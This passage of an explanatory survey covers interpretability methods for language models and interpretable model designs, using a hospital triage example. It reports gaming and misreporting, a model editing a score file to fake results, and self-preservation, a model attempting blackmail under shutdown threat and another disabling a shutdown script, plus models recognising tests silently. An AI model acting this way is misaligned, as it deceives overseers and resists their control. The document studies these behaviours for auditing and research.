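The Jacobian lens estimates this change and corrects for it. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of a very small change in the j-th number of the earlier state. Attention carries information forward, so a change at position t can affect the final state at t and at every later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average over all these pairs of positions and over many prompts:

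J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for all t′ ≥ t,

Jacobian lens(h) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h).

In an invented model, each state has only two numbers. In the final state, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "fly". A middle layer instead stores "spider" in the second number, and its state is (0, 2). The logit lens gives "spider" 0 and "fly" 2, which is the wrong way round. In one prompt, each unit added to the middle layer's second number raises the final score for "spider" by 1.2 and the score for "fly" by 0.9. In another prompt, it raises the score for "spider" by 0.8 and lowers the score for "fly" by 0.9. These derivatives average 1 for "spider" and 0 for "fly", so the Jacobian lens gives "spider" 2 and "fly" 0.

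Averaging keeps the words that a state makes more likely across many texts and cancels effects peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, though ten prompts were enough to beat the logit lens in their tests. They compute one matrix per layer, once for each model. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, and apart from the rescaling, the reading is a dot product with that direction, as with a linear probe. Unlike a probe, the method needs no labeled text, and the direction comes from an effect on the output instead of a correlation.

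*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about the animal that spins webs, ending in "has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before anatomical words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

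Beyond that one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked that concept higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, though only modestly higher for two-step factual questions. A third method, the tuned lens, did worst. It learns a separate translation for each layer by training to match the model's final output, so it tends to give the answer early and miss the intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues see as an advantage for reading intermediate steps.

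In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mostly give the next token. Gurnee and colleagues locate the workspace in the layers in between. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, the lens directions could together reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore count as workspace contents only what can be reproduced by a few lens directions, usually at most 25, with positive strengths. By this measure, the workspace never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

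### Swapping one concept for another

A sensible list of words may be a by-product of a calculation elsewhere. To test whether the model uses the concepts causally, Gurnee and colleagues swap two of them inside the model. Suppose a state has a coordinate of 3 along the "spider" direction and 0.5 along the "ant" direction. The swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. Because the two directions may not be perpendicular to each other, the researchers solve for both coordinates together instead of taking separate dot products.

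Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answers 6 after the swap. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, describes a similar experiment with four questions about France. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency.

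Both examples are among the successes. The larger tests, in which a swap counts as successful only if the new answer becomes the model's first choice, had mixed results:

| What the researchers swapped | Model | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| The unspoken step in two-step questions | Haiku 4.5 | 54% of 50 |
| The same | Sonnet 4.5 | 70% of 50 |
| The same | Opus 4.5 | 70% of 50 |
| The subject of 16 kinds of question | Sonnet 4.5 | 76 of 192 |
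| The same, at double strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 101 of 192 |
| Countries only, at normal strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 42 of 48 |
| Number words only, at normal strength | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 48 |

The swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been weak in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them inside the workspace along directions that the lens does not find. A better lens would help an auditor only in the second case.

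The successful swaps also need checking, because the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8". The swap would then insert the new answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

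The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than other ways of representing the same concept. For 90 two-step questions, they found a direction for the unspoken concept by averaging activations, without using the lens. They then split it into a workspace part, which a few lens directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The workspace part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, or 6% when the researchers also held the workspace part at its original value so that later layers could not restore the concept there. This is strong evidence that the model causally uses the workspace part to answer this type of question.

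### What the model does without its workspace

The theory also predicts that many tasks will not need the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages that never named the language they were written in, and swapped the language in the workspace. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

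"Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks, including those where changing it made no difference. A word's appearance in the lens is therefore not enough to show that the model is using the concept for the task.

Conversely, a model can use information that the lens shows only when the model is asked about it. To break lines of text at the right width, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. While Sonnet 4.5 did this across 11 passages, numbers were almost entirely absent from the lens output. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the model's answer.

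In a broader experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was already about to produce, and measured the effect on 14 tasks. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and the model summarised and translated worse than the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold those steps internally.

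The hospital's task of sorting referral notes into "urgent" and "routine" may be closer to classifying sentiment than to counting a spider's legs. If so, the model could reach its answer without the workspace, and the patient's sex could influence that answer without appearing in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will use the workspace, so the hospital would have to test its own task with swaps before relying on the readout.

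### How closely this resembles the brain

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the experts Anthropic invited to comment on the research, call the result a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a testable, mechanistic version of their theory. They find it most interesting that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. They judge the workspace by two criteria from their earlier work. They think it meets the first, global availability (the capacity to select information for flexible use), but they see only preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring.

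They also list differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace by "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing jump in activity, and they objected in their first draft that nobody had shown this in Claude. Anthropic then ran an experiment, replacing a country's name with a numerical blend of two countries. In early layers, the model's state followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it usually settled close to one country or the other.

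Capacity is harder to compare because several lens directions may belong to one idea. About 25 directions are active at a time, whereas Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the workspace at once, and one or two in any single layer.

Other differences are permanent features of the design. A transformer has no loops within a single pass, although its layers work in sequence and it reads its own output back. Claude has no body, and conversations do not change its connections. For these reasons, Dehaene and Naccache urge caution about comparing Claude with a human mind.

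In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model 63 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different country. Removing the implied concept's direction from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it fail to avoid the concept about five times as often. The early representation seems to help the model avoid naming the concept. By analogy, a hospital that erased a model's representation of a patient's sex might also remove whatever the model uses to disregard the patient's sex.

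The lens's formula doesn't depend on the brain comparison, and Gurnee and colleagues found that even the logit lens recovers much of the same structure. The theory instead helped by suggesting what to measure and, most importantly, by predicting that removing the workspace would damage some abilities and spare others.

### Reading the lens during an audit

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested it in a scenario that asked it to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the score file instead of improving the system. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided on the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. An auditor could have discovered the edit from the file alone. The lens adds a possible motive, but in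 this case the evidence for it comes only from reading the words, without an intervention to test it.

A test of Sonnet 4.5 provides better evidence because the researchers did intervene. The model played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

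Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments and repeated the runs. The model now wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong. An auditor who had seen only the original 180 runs would have been too confident in the result. The lens output gave a reason to run this further experiment, which is an action in the sense of Orgad and colleagues.

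### What the lens misses

The lens can only list single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Many clinical terms are also longer than one token, so a hospital would often be reading fragments. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, from passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words. It reads and swaps longer words about as well as short ones. However, someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer before the intermediate steps.

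A list also does not show how its words are related. "Woman", "pain" and "anxiety" might mean that the model attributes the pain to anxiety, or only that the note mentions both. The researchers cannot make sense of some lists, and do not know whether these contain noise or something they fail to recognise.

Automatic behaviour is the most serious gap for safety monitoring. A model that had practised misconduct often enough might carry it out without using the workspace, as it does when breaking lines. Gurnee and colleagues therefore recommend the lens as one tool among several and do not claim that monitoring the workspace is sufficient.

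Some of the noise comes from the averaging, which gives every token position equal weight even though some positions have very noisy derivatives. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version, the J++ lens, which sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how the derivatives are computed and filters out words that keep appearing without good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original directly, but it is still restricted to single tokens. In their tests it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original, though they present the work as preliminary.

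Anyone with a model's weights can compute these lenses, and Anthropic has published code for the original, so a hospital that runs an open model could try one.

### Explanations in whole sentences

Activation explainers are language models that describe another model's activations in sentences, which a clinician would find easier to use than a ranked list of tokens. LatentQA and its successors, such as activation oracles, fine-tune a language model to answer questions about an activation it receives as input.

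A natural-language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder with text in the middle. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. No one has to write correct descriptions for training. But because the two models learn together, the first can add invented details that the second learns to use as a code, so the reconstruction may improve while the description becomes less true.

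Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with a method they call the oracle lens. They trained the rebuilding model first and then froze it, so it could not adapt to anything the describing model made up. They also required each reconstruction to be a weighted sum of directions for short phrases. This made the reconstructions less accurate, and the phrases explained on average only 31% of the variance in the rescaled activations.

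One example shows how a phrase could be more informative than a list of words. A user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain has gone. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the message, the Jacobian lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". On a similar prompt, the oracle lens, applied to Haiku 4.5, produced a phrase describing the dosage as toxic. The phrase identifies the danger, which a reader would have to guess from the list.

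To compare the tools in practice, the researchers gave an AI auditor six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and 18 claims about what had happened inside the model. The auditor had to decide whether each claim was true, using the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder. It did modestly better with the Jacobian lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims, and worse on one. Its results with the lens matched those with the natural-language autoencoder on four of the six transcripts and were clearly worse on the other two.

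In one of those two, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. According to the natural-language autoencoder, the model already represented the user as Russian at positions before the word "vodka". The Jacobian lens showed nothing Russian at those positions. The auditor lost marks for reporting this, but the answers used for grading came from earlier work with the same autoencoder. The lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoder may have described one that did not exist, and this benchmark cannot distinguish the two.

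Agreement between the tools is more informative, because they work so differently. Gurnee and colleagues examined about 94,000 positions at which Opus 4.6 began a reply. At 198 of them, the natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model recognised a test without saying so. A simple lens measure based on the words "fictional" and "simulation" separated these positions from a sample of the others with a score of 0.853, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So both tools are probably detecting something real, though they still disagree about many individual cases.

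### Whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself

Developers of explainers usually start from a copy of the target model because this works better than starting from a different model. A possible reason is the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can access internal variables that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. As Barez and colleagues state it, the hypothesis also holds that this access gives the model an advantage over other interpreters in explaining its own behaviour.

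Some direct evidence suggests that models can access their internal states. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models sometimes noticed concepts that researchers had added to their activations, without being trained to. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that a thought might have been implanted in it, and they added the lens direction for one of 100 concepts while the model read the question. The model named the concept in most trials. Someone reading the conversation could not have done this, because the text contained no clue.

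The researchers also found part of the mechanism. Switching off the 1% of attention heads that best carry lens directions from one position to another cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. But the researchers had written the start of the model's answer, which already said that the model had detected a thought. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can name an implanted concept, not whether it would notice one unprompted.

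The advantage of starting from a copy is weaker evidence that a model knows about its own workings. A copy represents concepts with the same directions as the original, so it should read the original's activations more easily even if neither model has such knowledge.

Several results count against the hypothesis. In work by Song and colleagues (2026), which Barez and colleagues review, models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) than at predicting that of other models. This suggests that they were reasoning about language models in general. Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier Anthropic research on addition, in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them.

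Explainers have also had negative results. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for reading activations, including activation oracles, and asked them to predict how a model would have behaved in altered situations. According to Barez and colleagues, these agents did no better than agents given only the transcripts. Li and colleagues (2026) showed that standard benchmarks for explainers can be solved without access to the target model's internals.

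Li and colleagues undermine the evidence that explainers read activations, because an explainer may score well on a benchmark by guessing from the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested usefulness instead and found no gain over the baseline. The explainer may still have read the activations correctly if the transcript already contained everything the agents needed. For the implanted concepts, the transcript did not contain all the necessary information. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

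The line-breaking experiment suggests another difficulty with asking a model to explain itself. The length of the line entered the workspace only when a question called for it. Similarly, a clinician who asks whether the patient's sex mattered may bring it into the workspace, though it was absent when the model chose "routine". The model could then describe its current state correctly and still give a wrong account of its earlier answer. An explainer that reads activations saved from the original run avoids this problem, because the clinician's later question cannot have altered them.

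A hospital could check such an explainer with little work by giving a second language model the same referral notes, answers and questions, but no activations. If the second model's explanations predict the effect of changing "Woman" to "Man" as well as the explainer's do, the activations have added nothing that the hospital can use.

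## Models built to be interpretable

Developers can also decide in advance how a model must process information and train it under that restriction. The hospital would commission a model in which anyone can look up how sex affects the score, instead of probing a finished language model for the patient's sex. The restriction may make the model less accurate or more expensive, and the main dispute is over how much.

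### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). In outline, the argument is:

1. A high-stakes decision needs an explanation that is true of the model behind it.
2. An explanation added to a black box afterwards is never completely true of it.
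3. An interpretable model is its own explanation, which is therefore true of it.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, developers can build an interpretable model about as accurate as the best black box.

Therefore, developers should use interpretable models for these decisions.

Rudin supports the second premise with a dilemma about simple models that imitate complex ones. If the imitation agreed with the original in every case, the hospital could use the imitation and discard the original. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the original for one patient in ten, and a clinician cannot easily tell which. This argument is convincing against imitations but weaker against activation patching, which can establish one true fact about the original model, such as that the patient's sex changed the answer, without reproducing the rest of the model's behavior.

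The third premise depends on the model's size. A decision tree with thousands of branches is also its own explanation, but no clinician could follow it. Rudin accepts that what counts as interpretable varies by field.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Rudin supports it by arguing that many datasets allow many different models with almost the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection of models probably includes a simple one. The standard example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It may use more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues found a three-condition rule based on age, sex and number of previous offences that was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

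Rudin's "probably" is the weak point, because a particular dataset may have no simple model as accurate as a black box. If the best simple model misses more heart attacks, patients are harmed. Rudin's milder proposal avoids this objection by asking anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of the best interpretable alternative, which lets people measure how much accuracy they would lose by using it.

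Interpretable models are harder to build for images and text than for tables. The brightness of one pixel has no meaning by itself, unlike a column headed "previous offences", so a short rule about pixels would explain nothing. Rudin's group responded with a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. However, the network compares them using its activations, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that such a network can rate two patches as similar when people see no resemblance.

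### One curve per input

Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are the strongest evidence for the fourth premise on data that comes in columns. An EBM computes

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for one of a few selected pairs. For a yes-or-no question, a standard formula then converts the score into a probability.

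Training resembles gradient boosting, except that each small tree may use only one input. The algorithm fits a tree to the remaining errors using the first input, adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the model, then does the same with the next input, cycling through all the inputs thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one input, the trees for an input such as age add up to a single curve. The algorithm then looks for the pairs of inputs that reduce the remaining error most and fits a surface to each.

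Suppose the hospital had its referral notes as columns, and an EBM gave these contributions for the woman of 54 with chest pain:

| Term | Contribution to the score for "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Constant | −1.0 |
| Age 54 | +0.4 |
| Chest pain | +1.5 |
| Woman | −0.5 |
| Woman with chest pain | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.2, a probability of 55% |

If both terms for sex are zero for men, a man with the same note scores 0.9, a probability of 71%. In the table, the −0.5 applies to all women and the −0.2 only to women with chest pain. Telling these two effects apart in a language model would take further patching experiments. As with a feature attribution, the hospital still can't tell from the table whether the lower score reflects a real difference in what patients need.

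A well-known case from medicine shows both the benefit and this limit. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. A rule-learning method trained on the same data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the network might have learned the same thing or something worse. The pattern was real, because asthma patients with pneumonia often went straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death.

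Caruana and colleagues returned to this problem in 2015 with the type of additive model that EBMs implement. A doctor could see the asthma term and remove it. The restriction to additive models did not reduce accuracy here. The model scored 0.858 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.846 for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

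EBMs are fast to use but take longer to train than ordinary gradient boosting models. They also cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs together. Correlated inputs are a bigger problem for anyone editing an EBM. If the data also records inhaler prescriptions, removing the asthma term may leave much of the asthma effect in the inhaler term. Still, a bank or public authority that works with tabular data has little reason not to try an EBM first. Amsterdam chose one for a pilot that selected welfare applications for investigation.

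Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, extend the additive idea to images. In their networks, the answer is still a weighted sum of interpretable inputs, such as pixels, but a neural network chooses the weights anew for each image:

score = a + Σ πᵢ(x)zᵢ,

where zᵢ is an input and πᵢ(x) is its weight for image x. The network makes its prediction by adding up these contributions, whereas attribution methods such as SHAP estimate contributions afterwards, from how the output changes when the inputs do. That turned out not to be enough. In tests on artificial pictures of shapes, one version classified accurately while its weights picked out the relevant shape hardly better than chance. Versions with a component suited to spatial patterns did much better. Even then, a radiologist would learn which pixels counted towards "tumour", and the network that decided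 how much they count would remain opaque.

### Named concepts as an intermediate step

Concept bottleneck models require a network to describe a scan in the terms radiologists use, such as narrowed joints and bone spurs. Koh and colleagues introduced the design under this name in 2020. One part of the model predicts a list of concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the answer from the list alone. A clinician who disagrees with an entry can overwrite it and see a new answer.

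A bottleneck model needs training data labeled with every concept, and it is less accurate than an ordinary network on some tasks. Koh and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on knee X-rays, where the model predicted the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species, the error rate was about 17% for an ordinary network, 20% for a bottleneck model trained as a whole, and 24% for one whose two parts were trained independently. Replacing the model's predictions for two concepts with their true values reduced the typical error on the knee X-rays by about a quarter.

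Training the parts together minimises

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

and this is where leakage begins. If the list lacks something useful for the answer, the first part can reduce the total by hiding it in the concept values. Suppose the hospital's model reports "severe pain" as 0.97 for men and 0.93 for women with equally severe pain. Both look like "yes" to a clinician. But if the second part computes 20 × pain − 19, the man scores 0.4 and the woman −0.4, so only the man is "urgent". The patient's sex has decided the answer, although no concept on the list mentions sex.

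Leakage can occur even when the first part never trains on the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict only whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, both correct predictions are "no". A second model could still tell odd digits from even ones better than chance, using small differences between the predicted probabilities.

The hidden information also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose the value for "sudden onset" also carries information about pain. If a clinician changes "severe pain" from no to yes, the "sudden onset" value still indicates no severe pain, so the second part's answer may not change. Corrections can also fail if the design lets information bypass the concepts. For example, if a concept can add at most 1 to the score and the bypass contributes −3, the total stays negative even when the concept is switched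 on.

Leakage can be reduced, but doing so lowers accuracy. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 leaves much less room for hidden information. Training the second part on the true concept labels instead of the predicted values also helps, because it never learns to use the decimals. Koh and colleagues' independently trained bird model was trained this way and made the most errors, so part of the jointly trained model's advantage may have come from leakage. A hospital comparing two bottleneck models therefore has reason to consider leakage as well as accuracy.

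### Transformers with few connections

A model that has to write text would require more than curves or a list of concepts, since nobody could list everything it needs. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the model's connections, without specifying its concepts in advance.

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to a large part of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up many of the few connections left.

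They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that could still do the task when all the others were fixed at their average values. When sparse and ordinary models had the same general ability, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

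The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. Deleting these components broke the behaviour, but deleting the rest of the network did not.

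Another circuit determined whether to close one bracket or two by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over the preceding text. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets in long lists, and it did. This result is better evidence for their explanation than a plausible diagram, because they used the explanation to predict a mistake on inputs it had not been built from.

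Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, both in training and in use. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas the smaller Gemma 2 model has 2 billion. They have begun training sparse models as readable counterparts to existing ordinary ones. This might avoid the extra computation in use, but it would bring back the question of whether an explanation of the sparse model is also true of the original.

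### Steerling-8B and Clarity

Guide Labs has taken the concept bottleneck furthest towards a general language model. In February 2026, it released the weights of a model with about 8 billion parameters. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model splits its internal state into three parts: about 33,000 "known" concepts with labels from training, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual for everything else. The model scores each possible token by adding the contributions of all three parts, so a user can see how much each concept contributed and change its strength without retraining.

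The reported performance penalty is much smaller than for weight-sparse transformers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a later technical report on the model, puts its average benchmark score within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the interpretable design on performance, which would require an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

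Guide Labs' main evidence that the model relies on its concepts is that they account for over 84% of the contribution to its token scores on held-out text. That figure combines the known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from concepts labeled in training. Someone has to name the discovered ones afterwards, as with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and Lobet and Chiaromonte object that such naming is subjective. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual had little effect on several benchmarks, which is evidence against a large bypass but not against leakage within the concepts.

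A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B* warns that training the concept values to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The additive design answers part of this objection, because any concept with a non-zero contribution changes the scores. But the layers before the concepts are an ordinary opaque network. They may already have computed the answer "routine" and then activated the concepts that produce it. The list of concepts would then describe the answer more than the reasoning behind it.

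Guide Labs reports that the known concepts can be detected in new text with a score of 96.2%, where guessing would score 50%. That supports using the concepts for measurement, but causal use requires intervening on them. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), the company traced harmful outputs, such as instructions for explosives, to concepts and then suppressed those concepts. The only independent test so far seems to be *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), in which editing concepts related to medical hazards corrected missed emergencies no better than editing random ones. Only the company's own evidence supports the benchmark scores, the 84% share, the detection score and the success of suppression, but outsiders could check most of these because the weights are public.

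In June 2026, Guide Labs opened Clarity, a chat service built on a version of Steerling trained to follow instructions, to invited users. According to *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), a user can click on a passage of an answer to see the concepts behind it and the training passages most similar to the answer. In its February release, Guide Labs had promised to trace the data that drove an output. Showing similar passages falls short of that, since a model may produce the same answer without having seen a given similar passage. Guide Labs had also promised to trace outputs to the prompt, which Clarity could not yet do at launch.

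Users can search for any concept and strengthen or suppress it. In one demonstration, strengthening "Marine Sea Life" turns an answer about African animals towards fish. Plant and Guo concede that a different prompt can often do the same. They see more value in suppression, where they consider prompts less reliable. They give no measurements of either.

Plant and Guo's example of suppression starts with a description that assumes a computer scientist is a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral, and they conclude that one can be more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring. One description is very little evidence for that, because the model might avoid gendered words and still rate a woman's application lower. To find out, an employer would have to submit matched applications from women and men with the concept suppressed.

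## What stands between a research method and routine use

Guide Labs published Steerling's weights, so outsiders can test the company's claims. Most organisations cannot test the models they use in this way. They send text to a supplier's machines and get text back, which rules out every method that reads or changes activations. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, a requirement that Orgad and colleagues call the open-weights assumption. Yet much of the field's motivation comes from worries about powerful models whose owners keep both private.

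### Who can see the activations

| Route to the model | What the user gets | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's ordinary interface | Text, sometimes with probabilities for the likeliest tokens | Change the input and compare answers; compute feature attributions |
| Chat service that displays concepts, such as Clarity | Text and the concepts the supplier chooses to show | Read those concepts and adjust their strength |
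| Remote research service | Activations of an open model on someone else's machines | Train probes, patch and steer |
| Open weights on one's own machines | Every weight and activation, but usually not the training data | Use any method that doesn't need the training data |

The best-known remote service is the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project. It hosts large open models, and researchers send it short programs that record or alter activations. A university can use it instead of buying the hardware, but a hospital could hardly send it real referral notes. The hospital could develop a method there on invented notes and then run it on its own machines.

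Running an open model in-house gives the hospital the most access. Llama 3.3 70B, the model in the AuditBench experiments, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. The hospital would also have to accept anything the open model does worse than the supplier's. If the open model misses urgent cases more often, being able to inspect it may not be worth that.

A supplier could also run a probe itself and return only the score. The hospital would send labelled notes, and the supplier would train the probe on them and return a score with each of the model's answers. Neither side would have to hand over anything secret, and the hospital could check the scores on notes it had held back. This would test how well the probe measures something, but to test whether the model uses what the probe measures, the hospital would also need the supplier to offer patching. Suppliers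 have a reason to be careful about sharing scores from safety probes, because an attacker who sees the score can keep rewording a request until the score falls.

Outside evaluators can negotiate more access than customers get, such as access before release or to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. This helps them test behaviour but doesn't give them access to activations, so developers are still best placed to look inside their own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate after a Claude model misbehaved during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. A hospital whose supplier's model had missed a heart attack would need similar help from the supplier.

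### Computing cost and delay

The cost of reading activations depends greatly on the method. The smaller Gemma 2 model does about 2 billion multiplications for each token it reads, and its residual stream has 2,304 numbers. The extra work follows from the sizes of the matrices:

| Method | Extra multiplications per token | Compared with the model's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 2,304 | About a millionth |
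| SAE with 73,728 entries at one layer | 170 million | 8% |
| The same SAE at all 26 layers | 4.4 billion | 220% |
| Jacobian lens at one layer, all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary | 595 million | 30% |
| Patching one component | Up to 2 billion | Up to 100% |

These are counts, not measured times, and real delays also depend on the hardware and how much data it has to move. But the counts explain why companies deploy probes first. A lens that covers only 20 words of interest would also take little compute, since it needs 20 rows of the vocabulary matrix instead of 256,000.

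Patching is slow because each component needs its own run. This Gemma model has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, so testing all of them on one pair of notes takes 234 runs. At a twentieth of a second per run, that is about 12 seconds for one patient and over three hours for a thousand. This is fast enough for an audit, but a triage nurse may not want to wait 12 seconds for every patient. The gradient shortcut avoids this wait but is less accurate.

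Storage can be a bigger problem than calculation. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on 500 million tokens. Saving the activations for that many tokens at a single layer takes 2.3 terabytes, at two bytes per number, unless the software discards them as it goes. If the text is patient notes, the hospital also has to protect the saved activations, because a probe may be able to recover personal details from them.

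Cost affects the choice of method even at the largest companies. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Methods that use the model's internals were expensive to apply to a model of that size, so the team first read the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need the more expensive methods.

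### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to one version of one model. Another version can behave identically and still make the probe useless, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a probe along (0.6, 0.8) read 2.0 on the activation (2, 1). If a new version rotates all its activations by a quarter-turn, that activation becomes (−1, 2), and the old probe reads 1.0. A probe along (−0.8, 0.6) would still read 2.0, but the hospital would have to find that new direction.

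Nothing makes a model trained from scratch use the same directions as its predecessor. A model that the developer has only trained a little further starts from the old weights, so its directions may change much less, though how much less needs testing. Smith and colleagues' difficulties with chat prompts suggest that a dictionary from one stage of a model's development may not work as well at the next.

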